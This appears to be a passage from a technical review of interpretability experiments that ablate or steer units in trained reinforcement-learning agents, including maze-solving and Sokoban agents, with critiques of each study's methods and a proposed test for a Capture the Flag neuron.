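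Whether a set is unique can also depend on how much error the researchers accept. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for the smallest groups of neurons that could reproduce the behaviour of a network wired according to a map of real neural connections. Only one of the smallest groups it found passed at a tolerance of 0.05, but at least three different groups of 148 or 149 neurons passed at 0.10. One neuron could partly replace another and also made its own contribution to accuracy, so the study describes it as neither necessary nor inert.

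## What happens when groups of units are removed from a trained agent?

In experiments on trained agents, removing nearly a third of a layer's units can leave performance intact or ruin it, depending on the task and the layer. Most of these experiments are weak evidence about selective units, because the researchers chose which units to remove by their position in the layer.

Researchers remove groups of units because removing one unit at a time misses redundancy, but the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable, as *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) points out. A layer of 400 units has 79,800 pairs and about 3 × 10³³ groups of 20. Experimenters can test only a tiny fraction of them, so the conclusions depend on how they choose which groups to test.

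### Three pole and pendulum tasks

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three control tasks. In cart-pole balancing, the agent moves a cart to keep an upright pole from falling. In cart-pole swing-up, it must first swing the pole up. Pendulum swing-up has no cart. Each agent had an actor network, which chose the actions, and a critic network, which estimated future reward and was needed only during training. The actor had two hidden layers, with 400 and 300 ReLU units.

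The researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the block along by 10 units and repeated the test. The blocks covered between 5% and 90% of a layer. The table shows how the return changed when they removed 30% of a layer.

| Task | 30% of the first layer removed | 30% of the second layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | No effect | Large drop in nearly every case |
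| Cart-pole swing-up | Usually a drop, sometimes no change or a rise | Large drop in nearly every case |
| Pendulum swing-up | Usually a drop, sometimes no change or a rise | A few large drops, but often no change or a rise |

Removing up to half of the units in the first layer generally did not prevent balancing. In the second layer, removing even a small share of units sharply lowered the return in both cart-pole tasks, while the pendulum agent still performed well with up to a third removed.

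Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. This fits the table, since the agent whose task had no swing-up tolerated damage to the first layer, and the agent whose task had no cart tolerated damage to the second. But they studied only one trained agent per task, so the differences between tasks could be due to variation between training runs.

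The number of blocks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each block of 120 units shares 110 with the next, so the 29 possible blocks in the first layer are equivalent to little more than three separate groups. A single important unit in the middle of the layer would belong to 12 successive blocks and could make all of them look important.

Zeroing a block also removes any constant contribution it makes to the action, as zeroing unit b did in the earlier four-unit network. Mean ablation would have shown how much of the damage came from losing that constant contribution.

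Meyes and colleagues propose that some removals raised the return because certain units compete with each other. The increases could also be due to chance. An easier starting position could raise the return, and they don't report how many episodes they ran for each removal or whether all episodes started from the same position.

### Activity that follows the action

Meyes and colleagues measured how specialised each unit was for the agent's actions, rather than for states of the game, by calculating the Pearson correlation between the unit's activation and the agent's action over an episode. Like the rank correlation in the classifier studies, this runs from −1 to 1, but it measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. A unit that is active mainly when the agent pushes the cart to the right would have a strong correlation.

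For each damaged network, the researchers calculated the mean and variance of these correlations across units and compared them with the return. In cart-pole balancing, only networks with a low mean and a low variance achieved high returns. In cart-pole swing-up, high returns were associated with a low variance. In the pendulum task, the networks with the highest returns had both a high mean and a high variance.

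Meyes and colleagues conclude that controlling a cart requires units with general roles, while swinging up a pendulum requires units with specific ones. They see a parallel between the cart tasks and Morcos and colleagues' finding that image classifiers rely more on single units when they memorise.

The mean and variance of the units' correlations with the action are imperfect measures of specialisation, because either can be 0 even when every unit correlates strongly with the action. The mean would be 0 if half the units had a correlation of 0.8 and the other half −0.8, and the variance would be 0 if every unit had a correlation of 0.8.

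Meyes and colleagues also changed their hypothesis to fit the results. In cart-pole swing-up, removing units 100 to 119 of the first layer produced a high mean and variance, and the agent failed, as they had predicted. The agent also failed without units 270 to 289, but the mean and variance were low, so they extended the hypothesis to let very low values explain failure too. Since the pendulum results were the reverse of the original prediction, it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

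A more serious problem is that they measured the correlations in the damaged agents, where failure itself can change them. Suppose the action equals a unit's activation plus other, independent influences with a standard deviation of 1. If the activation has a standard deviation of s, its correlation with the action is

s / √(s² + 1)

While the pole is balanced, the unit's activation might hardly vary, with s = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.20. If the pole falls and spins, the activation might vary widely, with s = 3 and a correlation of 0.95. The unit and its weights are the same in both cases, so the strong correlation is a result of the failure, not its cause. Something like this could well have happened, because in one failed episode the pole spun at high speed until the end. Feeding the same recorded states to the intact and damaged networks would have avoided the problem.

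The choice of blocks also prevents any conclusion about specialised units. The units in a fully connected layer have no natural order, because swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Removing units 100 to 119 is therefore much like removing 20 units at random. Meyes and colleagues did not compare removing the units most correlated with the action to removing the least correlated ones.

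They have better evidence that many units act together. They used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to map the activity of a whole layer during swing-up and balancing. Once the pole was up, the activity alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart, although individual units correlated only weakly with the action. Many weak correlations can add up to a strong one. If 400 units each have a correlation of 0.2 with the action and otherwise vary independently, their average has a correlation of 0.97 with it.

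Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the same state may produce different activity depending on when it occurs. But their actor has no memory, so identical inputs always produce identical activations. The two paths more likely reflect small differences in the input, such as which way the pole is falling.

### A robot guiding a loop along a wire

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) removed groups of units from the actor network of a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. The network took an image as input and output how far the robot should move forwards, move sideways and rotate. The researchers divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups, set one group at a time to zero, and recorded the network's outputs for 24 images. They did this for five networks, each trained from scratch.

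Only a few removals in each network changed the movements much, and none eliminated a movement. Removing a given group shifted the output in the same direction whatever the image showed. The researchers sorted all 50 removals by their effects and found six clusters, each containing groups from at least four of the five networks. They concluded that networks develop specialised regions, as brains do, and that similar regions appear each time the network is trained.

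This conclusion is stronger than the results support. The clusters were not well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1. Similar clusters might also appear without any specialisation. If each group pushes in the same direction for every image, groups from any five networks are likely to fall into a few similar clusters, because a group can only push sideways movement left or right and rotation left or right. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks would have tested this.

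Zeroing a group that made a large, nearly constant contribution to the output would also shift the output in the same direction for every image. The experiment could therefore show which groups influence which movements, but not whether those groups respond to the shape of the wire. It also did not test whether the damaged robot could still follow the wire. Its advantage over the later pole study is that the intact and damaged networks received the same images, so the damaged network's errors could not change its input.

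### Removing units chosen for their activity

Two other studies chose units by what the units respond to. In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues trained an agent to find a hidden goal in a square arena. Some of its units were active at regularly spaced locations, like grid cells in rodent brains. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the layer containing these units, and its policy network received this "goal code" as an input for the rest of the episode.

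When Banino and colleagues silenced the most grid-like 25% of the goal code, the agent scored an average of 126.1 over 100 episodes, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random 25%. At 10 points per visit, that is about 12.6 visits to the goal instead of 15.3. This is evidence that the selective units mattered more than others, but the comparison was not quite even. When choosing the random units, they spared those that strongly signalled the agent's direction, because they considered that information crucial. They don't mention doing the same when they silenced the grid-like units. They also tested only their best agent, which they had trained with parts of the goal code missing so that it would not fail completely when they silenced units.

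In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control a simulated rat. In one task, the rat had to tap a ball twice with a precise delay between taps. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during a particular movement, then fixed the top-ranked units at their mean activation. Fixing 64 of the 128 units in the last layer before the output disrupted a spinning jump. Doing the same in an earlier recurrent layer usually left the jump intact, although the rat sometimes missed the target.

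The units near the output were therefore more important for producing the movement. It is less clear whether this was because of their selectivity, since Merel and colleagues do not report fixing 64 less responsive units in the same layer. Fixing any half of the layer might disrupt the jump.

### Protecting neurons that track success

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for what they call "RL skill neurons", whose activity tracks how well an agent is doing. At each step, they check whether a neuron's activation is above its own average and whether the agent's performance is above its average. If the two answers agree in a share A of the steps, the neuron's score is

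score = max(A, 1 − A)

A neuron that is usually less active during success can therefore score just as highly as one that is more active.

A neuron can have a high score without contributing to success. If the agent's performance is above average in 90% of steps, and an unrelated neuron's activity is also above its average in 90% of steps, the two will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of steps. In a task such as opening a drawer, a neuron might also become active because the agent sees that the drawer is already open.

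Lan and colleagues use the scores to stop agents from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. During later training, they multiply the updates to a skill neuron's incoming weights by 0.2 × (1 − score). For a neuron with a score of 0.9, this leaves 2% of the normal update. They also let the agent replay some of its experience from earlier tasks. The table shows average success rates for simulated robots that learned two tasks in turn, with three training runs per result.

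| Tasks | Replay only | Replay and random neurons protected | Replay and skill neurons protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window, close a window | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Open a drawer, close a drawer | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Press a button, open a window | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Protecting random neurons was no better than replay alone, so it matters which neurons are protected. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with success, because the researchers intervened in learning and used random neurons as a control.

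However, they never silenced a skill neuron in a trained agent. Their ablation study, like the one in the Capture the Flag preprint, removes parts of the training method. They suggest adjusting the neurons' activations as future work. The experiment shows that preserving these neurons' incoming weights helps the agent keep a skill during later learning, but it does not show that the agent needs the neurons to perform the skill.

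Protecting only the critic's skill neurons gave success rates of 0.79 to 0.86, slightly better than the 0.76 to 0.81 from protecting only the actor's. But silencing a critic neuron after training could not change the agent's behaviour, so a neuron can help an agent retain a skill without being necessary for using it.

### Changing the input instead of the unit

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron a label describing when it is active. They studied networks that play the card game Blackjack and networks that land a simulated spacecraft. They first defined simple facts, such as "the player's cards total 17", and then searched for the combination of up to five facts that best matched each neuron's activity. Their measure of the match is the Jaccard similarity:

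J = (states where the neuron is active and the label is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

This avoids the problem with accuracy in the Capture the Flag study, because a neuron that is never active scores 0 no matter how rare the labelled state is.

One Blackjack neuron's activity matched hands totalling 17 to 21 with a Jaccard similarity of 0.92. Its outgoing weights favoured sticking (taking no more cards) over hitting (taking another). To test the label, Jiang and colleagues changed the player's total from 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9. The neuron's activation fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent hit instead of sticking. Similarly, when they moved the spacecraft from the right of the landing pad to the left, another neuron turned off and the agent switched engines. They conclude that the labels "genuinely capture the network's decision-making logic".

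These tests support the labels as descriptions of what activates the neurons, but they do not show that the decisions depend on the neurons. Changing the total from 20 to 14 changes the activity of every unit that responds to the total, and it would also change any competent player's decision. In the four-unit network, unit r would pass the same test despite having no effect on the score, because changing whether the teammate holds the flag changes both r's activity and the agent's decision.

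Testing whether the agent needs the Blackjack neuron requires keeping the cards the same and changing only the neuron. Because it connects directly to the outputs for the two actions, the effect is easy to calculate. Its weights are 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for hitting, so zeroing it at a total of 20 would reduce sticking's lead by

2.044 × (0.371 − 0.157) = 0.44

The agent's decision would change only if sticking had been ahead by less than 0.44. Jiang and colleagues do not report the lead, so we can't tell whether the neuron was necessary for this decision.

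An experimenter could test whether the neuron is responsible for the switch from sticking to hitting by changing the total from 20 to 14 while holding the neuron at the value it had at 20. If the agent still hit, the switch would not depend on the fall in that neuron's activity.

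## Do units that track a goal or a plan control an agent's actions?

Researchers have changed where maze-running and Sokoban-playing agents go by editing channels that track a goal or a plan, so these channels can influence the agents' actions. There is less evidence that the agents need these channels. That evidence comes from experiments that remove channels, groups of channels, or directions in a hidden state. None of these experiments silences a single neuron like those in the Capture the Flag agent.

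In the Blackjack test, Jiang and colleagues changed the game and observed how the neuron responded. Most of the experiments below change the activations instead of the game.

### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. The square where these two routes split is called the decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

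The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different parts of the same maze, looked at pictures of the channels, and picked out 11 whose activations followed the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations appear at the grid position that corresponds to the cheese's location. Because they chose the channels by eye, it is hard to say how sharply these 11 differ from the other 117.

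They then replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should mislead the agent. In 200 mazes, replacements from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

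Mini and colleagues ran a further test in 30 mazes, with less favourable results. They averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square and included 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels, as expected if they track the cheese. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably also carry other information about the maze. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. The average effects are all small, probably because most squares in a maze are in corridors with only one sensible way to go.

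Resampling is a form of ablation, so the 11 channels as a group count as necessary for some choices at decision squares. However, resampling gives the agent false information about the cheese instead of removing the information. In the four-unit network, copying the "flag held" value into one of two redundant units changed the agent's decision, although the agent could do without either one. The mouse might likewise find the cheese without these 11 channels if no false information pointed it elsewhere.

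### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a maze square they chose. The mouse often went towards that square, and in some mazes it ignored the real cheese. They picked 5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated a normalised path probability. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If the path has n steps and the agent gives probability πᵢ to the correct action at step i, then

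path probability = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

For a two-step path with step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is √0.36 = 0.6. Taking the root allows a fair comparison between long and short paths.

Editing only channel 55 gave an average path probability of 0.647 over all open squares in 13 × 13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The cheese was removed from the maze for these tests, so it could not draw the agent elsewhere. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, and making no edit worked worse than both edits.

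The difference between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds over many steps. On a ten-step path with exactly these averages, the mouse would walk straight to the target with a probability of 0.647¹⁰, or 1.3%, after the first edit and 2.6% after the second. Both figures are low because they exclude journeys in which the mouse pauses or turns back but still reaches the target.

The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Because real cheese worked better than the edits, Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese besides these 11 channels. That is likely, but the edit is also a crude imitation, since real cheese doesn't produce just one high value in each channel. Copying the natural activations of all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would help distinguish the two explanations.

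It is also unclear whether the channels represent a goal. They could record only where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine whether the mouse goes there. The team's original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes them as passing the location of the cheese to goal-oriented circuits. Editing channel 55 can't show which interpretation is right, since a false location and a false goal would both send the mouse to the wrong square.

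In another experiment, Mini and colleagues used all 128 channels. They recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector throughout each maze made the mouse much less likely to choose the route to the cheese at decision squares. Adding it had no effect.

At the starting square, this subtraction must have the same effect as hiding the cheese, because it produces exactly the activations that the agent has without cheese. The result is informative only for the squares further on, where the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. The experiment shows that the layer's information about the cheese matters, but not that the 11 channels are the important ones. It also shows that an agent can depend on information even if adding more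 of it makes no difference.

### Why steering does not show necessity

Redirecting the mouse shows that channel 55 influences the agent's actions, but a unit can influence an action without being necessary for it. In the four-unit network, setting u1 to its "flag held" value when the teammate doesn't have the flag makes the agent follow the teammate. But if the teammate has the flag and u1 is set to 0.2, its value without the flag, the score is still 0.7 and the agent still follows.

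Both of these edits used values that u1 takes naturally. Steering often goes beyond the natural range, which makes it even weaker evidence. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined a direction in a language model's activations that is active when the model doesn't recognise a name. Pushing the activation far above its usual range made the model decline to answer questions about the person or thing named, but setting it to values within that range barely changed the model's answers.

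They propose two measures that use only natural values. Let D be the natural difference in behaviour between a situation that shows the behaviour and a matched one that doesn't. Installation copies the feature's value from the first situation into the second, and removal copies it the other way:

installation strength = (increase in the behaviour after installation) / D

removal strength = (decrease in the behaviour after removal) / D

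If the behaviour is following the teammate, u1 has an installation strength of 1 and a removal strength of 0. Che and Li found a similar pattern in the language model Llama, where a direction separating known from unknown names had strong installation but weak removal. In another model, Gemma, removal was stronger than installation, so one measure can't be used in place of the other.

Successful edits are also weak evidence about where a network stores information. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a language model in which editing one location seemed to give the strongest possible evidence that the location mattered, but the conclusion was wrong. For the maze agent, the resampling test is better evidence than the edit to channel 55 because it used activations the network itself had produced.

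### Removing a channel from the maze agent

The forum post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports a direct ablation in the same agent. It compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. In other mazes too, the sum of its activations was usually high when the route led up.

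The channel was less reliable when the cheese was outside the region used in training. In decision-square mazes where the channel's total was above 30, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. The author predicted that removing the channel would help the mouse if the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful.

In 1,000 such mazes, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time normally and 52% of the time with channel 121 set to zero. Zeroing the channel turned failure into success in 15.7% of mazes and success into failure in 3.5%, so it changed the outcome in 19.2%. The channel is necessary by the working definition because removing it changed behaviour, even though the success rate rose.

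Zero is a reasonable replacement value because channel 121 is often close to zero. The post points out that some channels in the layer are not, such as channel 7, which ranges from about 20 to 55. Comparing channel 121 with similarly active channels would have shown whether it was special.

The author also set 16 apparently important channels to zero at once. This changed the agent's preferences at many squares of the maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Checking only whether an agent succeeds can miss such changes. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), a maze-solving agent could still solve its mazes after a whole layer was removed, but it needed more steps on average.

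### The Sokoban agent and its path channels

The most detailed study of this kind concerns an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the agent stores and chooses its future moves.

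The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with convolutional layers. It has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, for a total of 96 channels in the hidden state. Every channel is a grid with the same layout as the board, so each activation corresponds to a square, though some channels are shifted by a square or two. The network runs through all three layers three times per move, and each run is called a tick. A small fully connected network then converts the last layer's activations into action probabilities.

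Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What a high activation indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more planned directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, shown at its own square |
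| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, shown at every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly the location of a target |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are called path channels. Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares. The "box down" channels are active at the first two squares of the route, and the "box right" channels at the next two. Together, these activations form a readable plan of the route.

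Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves from 10 to about 50 steps ahead. This lets the agent plan two pushes across the same square. If one box will cross the square moving right and another will later cross it moving down, a long-term "down" channel stores the later push, and a short-term "down" channel takes over once the first box has passed.

The labels are only approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels, 48.0% for combined channels and 40.2% even for channels without a label. When they used only the current board, the correlation was below 20% for every channel, so much of the information in the channels is about future moves.

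The connections between the channels help explain how the plan develops. Some convolutional filters start a path next to a box or a target, and others extend it one square at a time. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so that one direction dominates. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel and mostly similar connections in four more networks trained from different starting weights. They did not repeat the ablation and steering experiments on those networks.

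### Erasing the plan from memory

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the agent relies on the path channels by erasing what the channels had stored. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from a single observation and the channels they had left intact. The channel could still hold whatever the network can compute in one step, but it could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next.

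This disrupts the network less than fixing a channel at zero, because it keeps the activations closer to those in training. The difference can be large. Replacing the entire hidden state with its mean at the start of every step left the agent unable to solve any level, perhaps partly because the plan was lost and partly because the activations were unlike those in training.

The table shows how far the share of medium-difficulty levels solved fell, compared with the intact agent.

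| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random set matters because erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37 simply because there are more of them. When the numbers were equal, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage as erasing the others. This is some of the best evidence from any trained agent that the agent needs the units chosen for what they track, at least as a group.

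The path channels for a given direction are apparently not simple duplicates. The 37 random path channels were 63% of the total, and erasing them did 72% of the damage. If the channels had been interchangeable, the remaining 22 should have prevented most of it. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that some channels cover different time horizons, and that having channels in several layers lets the plan spread faster, because each convolution moves information by only one square.

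That limit also explains why erasing the stored plan hurts performance. In one step, the network can rebuild only the parts of the plan near a box or a target. The agent still solved more than 40% as many levels as before, presumably because it sees the whole board at every move and many moves don't require a long plan.

The study does not report erasing one path channel at a time, so no single channel has passed this test. It also measured only whether the agent solved the level. If a "box up" channel does what its label suggests, erasing it should mainly disrupt upward pushes, but a fall in the overall solve rate doesn't show which pushes were disrupted.

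A more specific test concerned dead ends. When a planned path runs into a wall, the network puts negative activations there. These spread back along the path and cancel it, so an alternative can develop. On one large level, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones in a single channel. The plan then ran through the wall, and the network failed to find the correct route.

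They repeated this edit in situations from 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. A few particular values in one channel can therefore be necessary for dropping a bad path. For the 512 levels, though, they measured only the stored plan, not the agent's moves.

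### Steering the next move

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. They tried this on 10,000 moves and counted how often they could produce any alternative action they aimed for. For comparison, they included scores from earlier work that edited directions found by probes.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
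| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels may have a strong effect despite their low score. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that their test also included moments when it was. If editing the channels worked 95% of the time when the agent wasn't pushing and never when it was, a test with 56% non-pushing moves would give a score of 53%. They didn't separate the two kinds of move, so their data don't test this explanation.

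Editing the next-action channels controls the agent almost perfectly, yet all eight belong to the 37 channels whose erasure lowered the solve rate by only 10.5%. Erasing their stored values has little effect because the network computes new ones from the plan at every step. The grid next-action channels extract the next move from the movement channels, and the pooled ones spread it across the board, where the final layers read it.

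An agent might have a memory unit that stores "go left" over many steps, and an action unit that copies the memory unit at each step and sets the action. Erasing the action unit's stored value would have no effect, because it copies the memory unit again before the agent moves. Erasing the memory unit's stored value would lose the plan. Overwriting the action unit just before the agent acts would change the action every time, even though the memory unit is intact. The action unit would therefore seem unnecessary in an experiment that only erases stored values, but essential in one that only overwrites current values.

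The same reasoning limits what the comparison between path channels and other channels can show. The ablation removes memory, and the path channels store the plan, so the comparison was bound to make them look more important to some extent. The result shows that the agent depends on stored plans and that these are mostly in the path channels, but the other 37 channels could still be important. A neuron in the Capture the Flag agent's hidden state could likewise either store information or relay it.

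### Earlier studies with probes

The probe scores in the table come from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, who studied the same type of agent. They trained linear probes to predict facts about the agent's future from its activations, then edited the activations to change each probe's prediction. If p is the probe's set of weights for the desired direction and h is the activations at a square, the edit was

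h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output for that direction to α. They set the outputs for the other directions to zero and chose the α that worked best. In the table below, F1 measures prediction by combining the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average success of edits | Best-case success |
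|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the next box and for the agent's direction predicted well, but editing what they had found rarely changed the agent's behaviour.

The best-case scores, which the later comparison uses, are generous because they count an edit as successful if it works for any of three alternative directions, provided the move doesn't obviously get a box stuck. If each attempt at changing the agent's direction succeeded independently with probability 7.1%, at least one of three would succeed 1 − 0.929³ = 19.8% of the time, close to the reported 20.7%. For boxes, the same calculation gives 87%, against a reported 82.5%. The scores for the path channels also count any alternative action, so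 they are probably inflated in the same way.

The 2025 study argues that probes do worse than path channels because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The main evidence is the gap between 53.2% and 20.7% for agent movement. For boxes, the scores of 86.3% and 82.5% each have a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

In most cases, when the researchers stopped steering the agent towards a poor plan, it formed a better one and followed it. Steering at every step can therefore control an agent without permanently changing what it is trying to do.

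Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited a similar Sokoban agent over whole episodes. They designed levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. At every step, they added a probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route. At first, they also added a direction pointing towards the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. They tested 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

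| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, but their success rate varied widely across the five sets of vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The agent had only two routes, so anything that disrupted the short one may have sent it down the long one. The probes were much more reliable, but without the random-vector control their effect would have seemed more specific than it was.

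Bush and colleagues found it easier to redirect the agent than a box, whereas the 2024 study found the opposite. This makes sense if agent-movement channels matter only while the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels for redirecting the agent, all the boxes were in one part of the board and the agent had to walk there first, so the edits took effect before it was pushing anything. The 2024 study tested ordinary difficult levels, where the agent often pushes boxes. The agents and the editing methods also differed, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

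### Directions that hold a learned route

The results described so far come from networks whose channels are laid out like the board. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with an ordinary recurrent hidden state, which makes it more like the FTW agent. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it in a 10 × 10 maze. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its memory, so it can explore first and then repeat the best route.

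To relate the memory to behaviour, Li and colleagues turned each route into a picture that was brightest along the path and dimmer farther from it. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the hidden units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the picture's values. The ten strongest pairs all had correlations above 0.7. For random hidden states constructed to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three.

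They next took the hidden state of an agent that had already learned a route and gave it to the agent at the start of an episode, either whole or with part of it replaced by random values.

| Hidden state at the start | Usual time to settle on the route |
|---|---|
| No memory of the maze | About 250 steps |
| Complete copy | About 50 steps |
| Only the behaviour-correlated directions copied, the rest random | About 50 steps |
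| Behaviour-correlated directions random, the rest copied | About 250 steps |

Randomising the behaviour-correlated directions removed the whole benefit of the copied memory, while randomising all the others removed none of it. In this agent, correlation with behaviour identified the part of the hidden state that carried the benefit. Randomising each set gives stronger evidence than steering alone, because it shows that the behaviour-correlated directions were both sufficient and necessary for using the learned route immediately.

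The agent lost its knowledge of one maze but not its ability to navigate. It went back to exploring and usually settled on a route after the normal 250 steps. The causal test also covered only one combination of task, network and training method. Li and colleagues did not compare the correlated directions with an equal number of random directions that varied just as much. Directions that naturally vary more may matter more regardless of what they correlate with, and the analysis had already discarded the directions that varied least.

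These directions also mix many units, as did the subspaces that Saha and colleagues removed. Randomising all of them could erase the route even if the agent could tolerate the loss of any one neuron.

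## How could one test whether a game-state neuron is necessary?

If the agent needs the neuron that tracks whether a teammate has the flag, overwriting that neuron should change the agent's choices more than overwriting comparable neurons does, and mainly while the teammate has the flag. The proposed experiment below would test this prediction using published methods. Nobody appears to have run it on the Capture the Flag agent.

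### Choosing the neuron and the opponents

Jaderberg and colleagues searched for selective neurons in 100 games and do not mention checking the chosen neurons in other games. The search picks the best of many neurons, so part of a chosen neuron's accuracy could be luck. The experimenter should choose the neuron on one set of games, then use different games to measure its selectivity and the effect of overwriting it.

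Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, split the data this way to study the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small as the model completed repeated word sequences. Huang chose the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage on half of the examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for random heads. The heads ranked almost the same in both halves, so luck played little part in the choice.

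The opponents have to be strong enough for a loss of skill to show. FTW agents won practically all their games against Bot 3, so a small loss of skill might not show in those results. Against intact copies of the same agent, the expected win rate with no loss of skill is 50%, which leaves plenty of room for a drop.

The test should also cover agents from several training runs. The 30 agents in one population are not independent, because weaker agents copied the networks of stronger ones during training.

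### Overwriting the neuron

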